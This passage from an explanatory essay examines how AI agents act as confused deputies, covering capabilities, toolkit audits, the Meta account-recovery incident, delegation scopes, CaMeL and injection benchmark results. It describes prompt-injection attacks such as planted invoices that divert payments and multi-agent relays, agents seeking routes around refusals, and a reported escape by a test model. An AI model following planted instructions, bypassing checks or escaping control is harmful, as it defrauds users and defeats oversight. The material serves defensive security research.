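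## When a properly identified agent serves the wrong party

A bank can know which assistant sent a payment order, for whom and under what limit, and still send the money to a thief. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the same kind of failure in a compiler, which destroyed a company's billing records even though every permission check worked as designed.

### The compiler and the billing file

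The events took place in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. (Hardy calls his account "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.) Tymshare kept its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The bills disappeared as follows:

1. Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they made the compiler record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT.
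2. To let it write there, they gave the compiler a "home files license," which is permission to write to any file in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
4. A user who had learned that name ran the compiler and gave (SYSX)BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system found that the compiler had a license for SYSX and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the bills.

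Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse to write in other people's directories, because users often had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to that directory. A ban on (SYSX)BILL alone would have protected only one of several sensitive files, and programmers would have had to extend it for each new one. The code that wrote the output was correct when programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the engineers added the license.

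Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It ran with the user's permissions, and the license added Tymshare's. The compiler needed Tymshare's permission for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it couldn't indicate which one a request relied on, so the operating system accepted either.

Tymshare then let a program choose between its two authorities. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would now fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

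The form "Agent for Alice" in the 1992 theory of authentication does a similar job, because it shows whose authority an order relies on. This is useful if the same assistant also works for Bob and might otherwise pay Alice's bills with his money. It doesn't help with the diverted payment, because the assistant already sends that payment on the right authority, which is Alice's.

### Capabilities and access lists

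With an access list, a program names the resource it wants, and the system then checks separately whether that program may use it. GNU's short entry *Confused deputy* describes Hardy's problem as a possible result of separating designation (specifying which resource a request is about) from authorization.

A capability is a reference to a resource that also carries permission to use it, and a program can't create one just by knowing the resource's name. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output file. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching capability. A user who may not write to (SYSX)BILL has no capability for that file to give the compiler, so knowing its name isn't enough to send debugging output there.

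Hardy had a commercial interest in this principle because his company, Key Logic, sold an operating system built on it. He reported that its capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because one mechanism replaced several. He also warned that when systems added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, the combined disadvantages sometimes outweighed the gains. This warning is relevant to AI agents because the banks and mail services they use mostly rely on accounts and access lists.

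### The capability that would have protected Alice

In Alice's case, the email designated account X, and her delegation supplied the authority to spend without tying it to a particular payee.

Suppose that the bank had instead issued a capability for each of her suppliers. If account Y is the one this supplier normally uses, the capability would be:

pay(from: Alice's account, to: account Y, limit: 500 euros)

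The harness would hold the capability, and the model would refer to it by a label such as "pay office supplier." The model could still copy account X from the email, but the payment operation would have no field for it, so the money would either go to account Y or not be sent.

A broader capability would not have stopped the theft:

pay(from: Alice's account, to: any account, limit: 500 euros)

This is also a reference that carries permission, and the thief can't forge it. But the assistant has to fill in the payee as an ordinary number, so the designation of the payee is again separate from the authorization to pay. The assistant would take the number from the email and pay the thief.

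Hardy's remedy also needs adjusting for payments. At Tymshare, the file at risk was the destination, so requiring a capability for the destination was enough. In a payment, the account at risk is the one the money comes from. A capability for the destination doesn't protect it, because the thief owns account X and could supply a genuine capability to deposit money there. Alice's capability therefore has to tie the source and the destination together.

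An access list that names approved payees would stop this payment too. Capabilities become more useful when the assistant pays many suppliers, because the harness can limit the step that pays the office supplier to that supplier's capability. With a general list, a planted instruction could still redirect the money to another approved payee. Neither method prevents the assistant from paying the right supplier twice.

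### What common agent software checks

Many companies build agents with ready-made toolkits, which do not check payees unless the company adds a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) reported an audit of three such toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of their public source code to see whether, after the model proposes a tool call, ordinary software checks the values in it against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

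None of the three did this by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model named and run it with the values the model supplied. LangChain usually checks the format of those values first, but a thief's account number has the same format as a supplier's. Stripe's toolkit lets a company restrict which actions an agent may take and what its key can do. Within those limits, the public code forwards amounts, customers and web addresses as the model wrote them.

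Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating," but "capability" here just means a tool available to the agent. If one of those tools can pay any account, the agent has the same broad permission that left Alice unprotected.

The findings concern defaults, and a company can add its own checks. The audit did not test live services or examine the software on Stripe's own servers. Mellafe Zuvic does not present the results as newly discovered vulnerabilities. *Delegation Without Trust* independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph.

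In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool call that a hijacked model might produce, instructing it to change the account that receives the merchant's payouts. LangChain's default software made the change. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, refused the same call because the new account was not on a list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also caps amounts, guards against repeated orders, and refuses any call that its policy doesn't cover or that causes an error.

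In further tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could adapt over 40 rounds. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls in the main control test. The prepared attempts exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as an amount. That value passed the check against the limit because it is never greater than anything.

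Ten legitimate calls are a small sample, and it is easy to reject an account that is missing from a list. Keeping the list correct is harder. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an attacker who misled the model could then change the policy. Under this rule, Alice's assistant could not add account X to the list after reading the email.

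### Meta's account recovery tool

A missing check of this kind contributed to one of the larger agent incidents of 2026. In March, Meta announced that it was extending AI support, including password resets, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. On May 31, Meta discovered that people were using the Instagram tool to take over other people's accounts.

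Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated June 5, explains what went wrong. A locked-out user could ask the tool to send a password reset link to an email address. The system should have checked that the address matched the one on the account, but it didn't, and sent the link to whatever address the person gave. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

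The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to April 17, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound because some of the logins may have been by the accounts' owners. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta disabled the tool, canceled the outstanding links and made affected users authenticate again. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, takeovers reportedly continued for a day after the company declared the flaw fixed.

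Press reports described hackers who simply asked a chatbot for access. Meta says in its letter that "the tool itself worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code. Both accounts can be right, because a chatbot that passes on requests is safe only if another part of the system checks them, and that part failed. Whether the language model should also have detected the problem depends on what Meta had designed it to check, which the letter doesn't describe.

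The case resembles Tymshare's more closely than Alice's. The attackers were the tool's users, so they did not need to hide instructions in a document. They named other people's accounts, and Meta's system supplied the authority to reset the passwords. If the tool could have sent a reset link only to the address already on the account, the attackers could not have supplied their own. But this restriction would also have shut out owners who had lost access to that address, so Meta would have needed another way to verify them.

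### When agents delegate to other agents

The problem gets worse when one agent passes work to another. Suppose Alice's assistant uses one sub-agent to read her mail and another to pay her bills. If both receive all of the assistant's authority, an attacker who takes control of the mail reader through a planted email can make it order payments directly.

Attenuation is the rule that each delegation may only narrow authority. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, published in August, builds a system around it called the Agentic Principal Chain. OAuth tokens can record a chain of agents, but Muruaga points out that recording a chain does not narrow the authority that passes along it. In this system, each agent has a scope with four parts:

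S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions that the policy prohibits. When an agent delegates, software outside the model combines the agent's scope, S₁, with the scope of the recipient's role, S₂:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and all the prohibitions that appear in either. For Alice's mail reader, the first two parts could work out like this:

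| | Resources | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's assistant | mailbox, bank account | read, pay |
| Mail-reader role | mailbox, calendar | read |
| What the mail reader receives | mailbox | read |

The mail reader can't pay anyone, and it can't open the calendar either, because the assistant had no access to pass on.

Each chain also has budgets, such as the number of irreversible actions and the total damage its agents could do. Muruaga defines an agent's maximal blast radius, BR, as the resources it can reach without exceeding the remaining damage budget, and proves that this set never grows from one agent in the chain (pᵢ₋₁) to the next (pᵢ):

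BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)

The proof shows that the set of permitted resources cannot grow, and neither can the remaining budget as long as each agent inherits the record of what earlier agents have used. A sub-agent can still receive everything its parent had. The proof covers only a single chain, so if the assistant divides the payments among ten sub-agents, the software has to charge all ten to one budget.

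The prohibited combinations are actions that are permitted separately but could cause harm together. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to send external mail, but not to do one after the other. This rule would stop the agent from fulfilling an emailed request for copies of Alice's bank statements, even if one sub-agent read them and another sent them. It would not stop an attacker who spread the two steps over separate sessions, because the system starts a new record for each session.

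Muruaga tested the software on 99 delegation chains with two to eight steps. It produced the expected result every time, refusing 76 and allowing 23. Muruaga also designed the scenarios, so the tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are sufficient.

The public benchmark tests are more informative. In AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results did not depend on the model's ability to resist. InjecAgent consists of 1,054 prepared attacks that either steal data or cause harm directly. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

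| Attack | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6 | 4.0 |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records or bookings | 90.5 | 12.1 |
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100 | 0 |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100 | 60.4 |

These results depend on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data-stealing attacks in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The protection also reduced the share of user tasks that agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed, by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve certain actions. The largest drop under the strict settings was in banking, where the share fell from 68.8% to 50.0%.

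The direct-harm attacks that still worked were single actions within the agent's scope. Muruaga leaves checking individual values, such as a payee, to other tools. Alice's diverted payment is a permitted action with one wrong value, so narrowing the authority at each step would not catch it. A ban on reading mail and then paying might catch it, but Alice asked her assistant to do both, and Muruaga's system lifts such a ban when the user's declared task includes both actions. An operator could instead list each supplier's account as a separate resource and give the payment sub-agent permission to pay only those accounts, much like the capability for account Y.

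### How often planted instructions succeed

These defenses would matter less if models reliably ignored planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in a public competition, where participants made 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. According to Muruaga's summary, every model complied at least some of the time, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The paper's co-authors include researchers from the security company Gray Swan, several AI developers, and government institutes in the United States and Britain.

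Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table lists some of these results from 2026. The Opus 4.8 coding figures come from VentureBeat (2026), the other Claude figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the OpenAI figures from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

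| Model | Test conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, with Anthropic's added safeguards | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
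| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks in the user's own messages, written by an OpenAI model | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material | 3.77% |

Resistance to prompt injection improved further in September. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of hidden instructions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the document.

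The percentages are not directly comparable because the tests differ in their attackers, settings and number of attempts. They also don't measure the chance of a breach in ordinary use. The 0% result doesn't rule out successful attacks. If an attacker could succeed in 2.3% of all browser scenarios like these, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time.

How often an agent acts on planted text also depends on its model. Mellafe Zuvic also summarized a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of cases on average, compared with 60.3% for twelve cheaper models of the kind a company might choose for high-volume work. The test used one author's collection of attacks, and some flagships did much worse than others.

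### Whether a model can learn whom to obey

A natural reply to Hardy's problem is to train models to recognize whose instructions count. Developers already do this, and the falling rates suggest that it works. Training can also cover situations the rule writers did not anticipate, without blocking legitimate tasks in advance. Companies also rely on training for human bookkeepers, although false notices of changed bank details fool some of them.

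But knowing whom to obey would not have prevented every failure of this kind. Tymshare's compiler followed the instructions of a legitimate user. The people who took over Instagram accounts were the support tool's users, so a model that faithfully obeyed its user could still have helped them. In both cases, the system needed to check whether the user had any right to the file or account.

Alice's thief can also use a statement instead of an order, such as "Our bank details have changed." An assistant that takes instructions only from Alice still has to decide whether to believe it. A well-trained model might notice that the account differs from last month's and ask her about it. But it may not be able to verify the change from her mailbox, because a thief who controls the supplier's email account can answer any message sent there.

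Suppose training works 99.9% of the time. If a thief sends false invoices for 480 euros to 100,000 people with assistants like Alice's, 100 of the assistants pay, and the thief collects 48,000 euros. Sending the emails costs very little. The failures are unlikely to be independent, because many assistants may use the same model. A thief could try different wordings on his own assistant and send out only the one that worked, so the average attack success rate in a test may understate what a patient attacker can achieve. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

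Better training reduces how often an assistant proposes a bad payment, while the assistant's authority determines which payments it can carry out. For suppliers that Alice already pays, a capability restricted to the usual account would block the diversion even if the model treated the email as genuine. No such capability exists yet for a new supplier or a changed account. The model can flag suspicious details, but Alice or someone she trusts has to verify the account before the assistant can pay into it.

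## The agent as an untrusted component

An engineer can build a harness on the assumption that the language model inside it might output anything at all. The reason for a bad output then stops mattering. A planted email, a misunderstanding and a random error all reach the harness as text, and the harness has to be safe whichever it gets. The model's output is only a proposal. Deterministic software, which always gives the same answer to the same input, decides whether to carry it out:

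For every output m that the model could produce, the harness carries out m only if policy(m) = allow.

This rule has to hold even if every output the model produces is bad, whereas injection tests estimate how often bad outputs occur. *Delegation Without Trust* calls its version the untrusted-model property and gives this reason: "Security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security." Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that it may be impossible to remove prompt injection completely, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

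In Alice's case, suppose the thief writes the model's output himself. He can propose the 480-euro payment to account X, but he can also propose 500 euros to account X forty times, because Alice's limit applies to each payment and not to the total. Someone who asked only how likely the model was to misread an invoice might miss that gap.

### What each check can see

A payment order from Alice's assistant might pass through the harness, a payment gateway (a service that forwards orders from many programs to banks) and the bank, each of which has different information.

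| | Information available | Possible checks | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Alice's request, her emails, her supplier records | Does the task call for a payment? Does the account match the supplier's record? | Whether a new account number is genuine |
| Payment gateway | This assistant's past and current orders | Is the payee on Alice's approved list? Is the daily total within a limit? Is this a repeat? | Which email the account number came from |
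| Bank | Credentials, the delegation, Alice's account | Is the token valid? Is the amount within 500 euros? Does the token allow this payee? | What Alice asked for |

The harness is the best place to stop the diverted payment because it has the most information. But it comes from the company that sold Alice the assistant, and a bug in it could let everything through. The gateway and the bank can repeat the payee check with less information, and they probably won't share the bug. Matt Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, likewise argues for pairing the harness with network controls, so that a request that exploits a harness bug still meets a second barrier.

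A check is only useful if it compares the model's output with something the model can't change. For example, the bank could compare the payee's name in the order with the name on account X, but if the model fills in the payee's name, a thief who controls the model can supply a name that matches. Standing instructions such as "never pay unknown accounts" aren't a check either, because the same model has to follow them, and Silverlock argues that a boundary doesn't count as one if someone can talk their way past it.

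### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a Google DeepMind design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Like Microsoft's FIDES, it separates a model that plans, here called the privileged model, from a quarantined model that reads untrusted text without tools. The programmer Simon Willison had proposed this arrangement in 2023. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. Following the account that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give of the design, Alice's request would go like this:

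1. The privileged model receives her request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any email.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the mail tool. It stores the emails and labels them with their source and the people who may read them.
3. The program asks the quarantined model to find the amount and the account number in each email, and to return them in a fixed format.
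4. The interpreter stores both values and labels them as derived from the email.
5. Before each payment, a policy function examines the call, its values and their labels. It returns "allowed" or "denied," with a reason.

(CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but they resemble the labels of information flow control more than Hardy's capabilities.) The program might be:

```
emails = search_mail("invoice")
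for email in emails:
    bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account.", email)
    send_money(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

An email cannot add steps to this program, a property engineers call control-flow integrity. If the email contains a request for Alice's bank statements, the program won't send them because it has no step that does so. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

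As with FIDES, the thief can still supply the account number for the last line, and an interpreter with no payment policy would send him the 480 euros. Separating the two models therefore protects Alice's bank statements, but the safety of her payment depends on step 5.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a strict rule for payments:

send_money is called ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted

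A value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or from the quarantined model. This rule blocks the payment to account X, along with every other invoice that arrives by email, because the amounts are tainted too. A policy that suits Alice better would look at the account number itself:

allow if account ∈ approved payees and amount ≤ 500 euros

The interpreter would then refuse account X and pay genuine invoices to the usual accounts. A false invoice could still make Alice pay a real supplier money she doesn't owe, but the thief would get nothing.

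### What AgentDojo measures

Most tests of these defenses use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a project Debenedetti led before leading CaMeL. As in the FIDES tests, an agent works on a user's task in a simulated environment that contains an attacker's planted text. Ordinary code then checks what changed in the environment, such as the inbox or the bank balance. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too.

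The benchmark reports three figures: the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. The first version had 629 pairs of tasks and attacks. One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, which is close to what Alice wants. The example attack for banking tells the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker. That attack adds an action, whereas Alice's thief changes one value in an action she requested. A defense can therefore do well on such attacks and still let the agent send Alice's money to the thief.

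*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The drop can be larger with a weaker model. Nikolaou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to run the 97 tasks without attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In 22 tasks the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In another 17, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT, their extension of it, blocked the plan for breaking a security rule. Six of those were among the 16 banking tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt, partly because the model has to write a whole program.

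*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested newer models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. A coordinating agent assigns parts of the user's request to specialized sub-agents, such as one for files and one for transactions. The researchers switched off all security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating the two models. Each figure is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of 949.

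| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 |

Nearly all of the average improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model might do better than the benchmark's fixed attacks. CaMeL also lowered the share of completed tasks on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A company that uses GPT-5.5 would thus complete fewer tasks with no measured improvement in security, so its reason for using CaMeL would have to be protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't yet include.

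### When one protected agent instructs another

The few attacks that still worked all used the same gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated it with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2:

1. A user asks the coordinator to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack.
2. The database agent fetches the records, which contain planted text asking for a copy to go to an outside email address.
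3. The coordinator has the records summarized without its privileged model seeing them, and puts the summary into a message: "Send this summary to Julie."
4. The notification agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the planted text and adds a line that emails the data to the outsider.

The system as a whole had no guarantee, even though every agent kept its own. Alice could lose money in the same way if her assistant's coordinator pasted an email into an instruction for a payment agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, if users can ask for any sequence of tool calls, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan.

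Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into an instruction and data. The interpreter rejects the instruction if any of it depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model can use the data by name but can't read them. No attack succeeded against this version with any of the five models, though its score on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 percentage points. The data keep their labels as they move between agents, so a policy on payees would still apply.

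### Simpler designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six design patterns, one of which CaMeL implements. The patterns are based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an email to Alice could still affect |
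|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | The values in those calls, including the account number |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that email |
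| Dual model | One model plans, another reads, and the planner handles the results by name | The extracted values |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The extracted values |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Anything in the email, since this pattern protects against text in the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. At worst, a malicious file can be misclassified as an invoice. They note that an attacker could achieve the same by submitting an actual invoice. This risk is acceptable if an accountant checks the invoices, but much less so if they are paid without review.

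Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. It lists three properties an agent can have: it can process untrustworthy inputs [A], access sensitive systems or private data [B], and change things or communicate externally [C]. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place.

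Alice's assistant has all three. Without [B] it would have no account to pay from. Her provider could limit [A] by showing it only mail from known senders, but that fails if the thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox. Or it could limit [C] by allowing payments only to approved accounts or after Alice confirms them. So the rule's three yes-or-no questions lead to the same payee check as before. Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still make mistakes or have excessive permissions, and that people may confirm warnings blindly.

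### What current software and standards provide

*Delegation Without Trust* examines how much of this protection a developer gets without building it. The paper considers four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent led by planted text to use permissions outside its task, and a compromised sub-agent. It derives eight requirements from these threats, including short-lived credentials and authority that only narrows. The most important requirement is that software outside the model makes every authorization decision, because a hijacked model that controls access will grant it.

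*Delegation Without Trust* found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, met none of the eight requirements by default. The researchers ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model and inspected the code of the other two. The paper gives partial credit to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, mainly because each token is tied to one server and verified by software outside the model. It also compares nine identity and delegation standards and finds that no single one covers all eight.

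To fill the gap, the researchers wrote about 160 lines of code that check every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent holding its parent's credential could perform all 8,100 available actions. With the checks, it could perform 1.5 on average, and each decision took less than three millionths of a second. The tests used no live model, and the 1.5 figure follows from the design because it is the average size of the delegated tasks. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

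Companies have made similar arguments to NIST, which requested comments on the security of AI agents by March 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), separately from its request about agent identity. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarizes more than 80 responses. Perplexity, the security companies CrowdStrike and Elastic, and the industry group Frontier Model Forum all argue for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Two policy organizations cited adaptive attacks that got past model defenses more than 90% of the time.

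CrowdStrike and Elastic sell security software, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a standard built around one architecture favors firms whose products already match it. Perplexity's agreement is harder to explain by commercial interest, since it makes agents and would have to add the layer to its own. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wants defenses based on a model's reasoning in addition to deterministic ones. It compares the deterministic defenses to seatbelts and brakes, which don't replace a driver who can notice a hazard.

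### Who writes the policy

Deterministic software enforces whatever rules it has, including bad ones. Someone has to decide which accounts Alice's assistant may pay, and a company with hundreds of agents has to make thousands of such decisions. Silverlock notes that the people responsible may grant too many permissions just to avoid support requests.

One response is to write rules for each kind of task instead of each run. Silverlock suggests reviewing those rules against what agents did. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system proposes removing it. If refusals keep coinciding with failed runs, it may propose adding a permission. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and an unused permission might exist for emergencies.

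Shi and colleagues would replace fixed permissions with a ratio:

trust in the agent's information and plan ÷ risk of the action ≥ threshold

The action proceeds if the ratio is high, goes to the user if it is middling, and is blocked if it is low. A payment to a new account based on one email should have a low ratio. But someone still has to choose the numbers, and if a language model estimates the trust, the thief can try to influence the estimate.

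The software that enforces a policy may have bugs too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews permission systems for agents and finds that many have formally specified policies, but none has a proof that its enforcement is correct. But a few hundred lines of code are still far easier to inspect and test than a language model. For a narrow job such as Alice's, the policy can be little more than a list of payees and two limits.

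### Tasks that resist a fixed plan

Some tasks can't start with a complete plan. If Alice tells her assistant to follow the instructions in her accountant's latest email, the planner can't write out the steps because it can't read the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a limit of the whole two-model approach. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models generally lose less from CaMeL's restrictions, but even a stronger planner can't plan from an email it hasn't read. Even for ordinary plans, they had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, since the planner writes code to process results it hasn't seen.

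Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they recommend building narrower ones. A narrower agent is sensible for paying invoices, but it lacks much of what makes a general assistant attractive.

A compromise is to set fixed rules for the clear cases and let a model judge the rest. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes a system that sends each request either to fixed rules or to a check that considers context and intent. The judging model could be wrong or hijacked, so the system avoids relying on a trusted model only for actions that the fixed rules cover. A careful designer would use fixed rules for payments and let the model judge decisions such as which newsletters to archive.

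### Harmless steps that combine into harm

A policy that approves actions one at a time can approve a harmful sequence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has committed to using two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Planted text could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Rules can cover sequences as well as single actions. CaMeLoT checks the privileged model's whole program before any of it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. One of its rules, for agents that respond to cyberattacks, is:

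no isolate_host until confirm_host

The rule forbids the agent from disconnecting a computer before confirming that it is the right one. An equivalent rule for Alice would forbid payment to a changed account until someone has confirmed the change. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven unsafe plans. CaMeLoT rejected all of them, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. They had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result doesn't indicate how common such plans are.

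Silverlock's design removes permissions as a task proceeds. In a worked example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. When the report arrives, the harness removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk before showing the report to the model. The agent then finds a ledger note with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and the harness blocks the attempt. The design only protects against dangers someone has foreseen, and a broad rule also blocks legitimate work.

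### Agents that look for another route

A capable agent may respond to a refusal by trying another tool or writing its own script, so it is less passive than the word "component" suggests. The assumption that the agent may produce "any output" covers these workarounds, but a design based on it protects only the routes that pass through a check. An agent that can run code may be able to reach the internet without using the harness's tools. In July 2026, an OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's server, according to a CNN report cited in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026).

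Silverlock proposes refusing everything the policy doesn't name and forcing network traffic through a second checkpoint, which should keep working where possible if the harness fails. Both controls get their rules from a shared system and must refuse requests if that system breaks. The guarantee then depends on nothing being able to bypass the checks, which an engineer has to test separately for every system.

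CaMeL leaves a gap for another risk covered by NIST's request, which is that a model nobody has compromised may still cause harm by pursuing misaligned objectives or exploiting a badly specified goal. CaMeL keeps attackers' text away from the privileged model, but it guarantees that the system will follow that model's program, even if the program is bad. In CaMeLoT, any value the privileged model writes directly into the program counts as trusted. If the model invented an account number, the rule against tainted recipients would let the payment through. Checking the number against Alice's approved payees would stop the payment, because that check doesn't depend on where the number came from.

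### Who answers for a component

When a machine part fails, the injured person complains to whoever made or operated the machine. Treating the agent as a component means Alice would complain to the same people, which is reasonable because the agent can't repay her. But this helps her only if she can find out who they are, and an incident report that lists the cause as "a model error" doesn't identify them.

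Silverlock proposes a log that ties each action to its task and to the person who started the task. The harness and other control points write the entries, because an attacker could influence the model's own account. For the diverted payment, the log would name Alice as the person who started the task and identify the task's rules. The person who approved those rules without a payee check is more accountable than she is. Silverlock gives each policy an owner, and a company could record that owner's name beside every decision made under the policy.

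The company also has to investigate the payment. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. Nobody broke into Alice's account, and the assistant had permission to pay, so a company that looks only for unauthorized access might never open a case.

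## Whether an AI agent is an agent in law

Suppose a human bookkeeper had sent Alice's 480 euros to the thief. A court could decide whether the payment counted as Alice's by applying the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and employees. In the United States, most of this law comes from court decisions. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and law professors, set out the rules in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Courts and legislatures widely treat the Restatement as authoritative, though it is not a statute.

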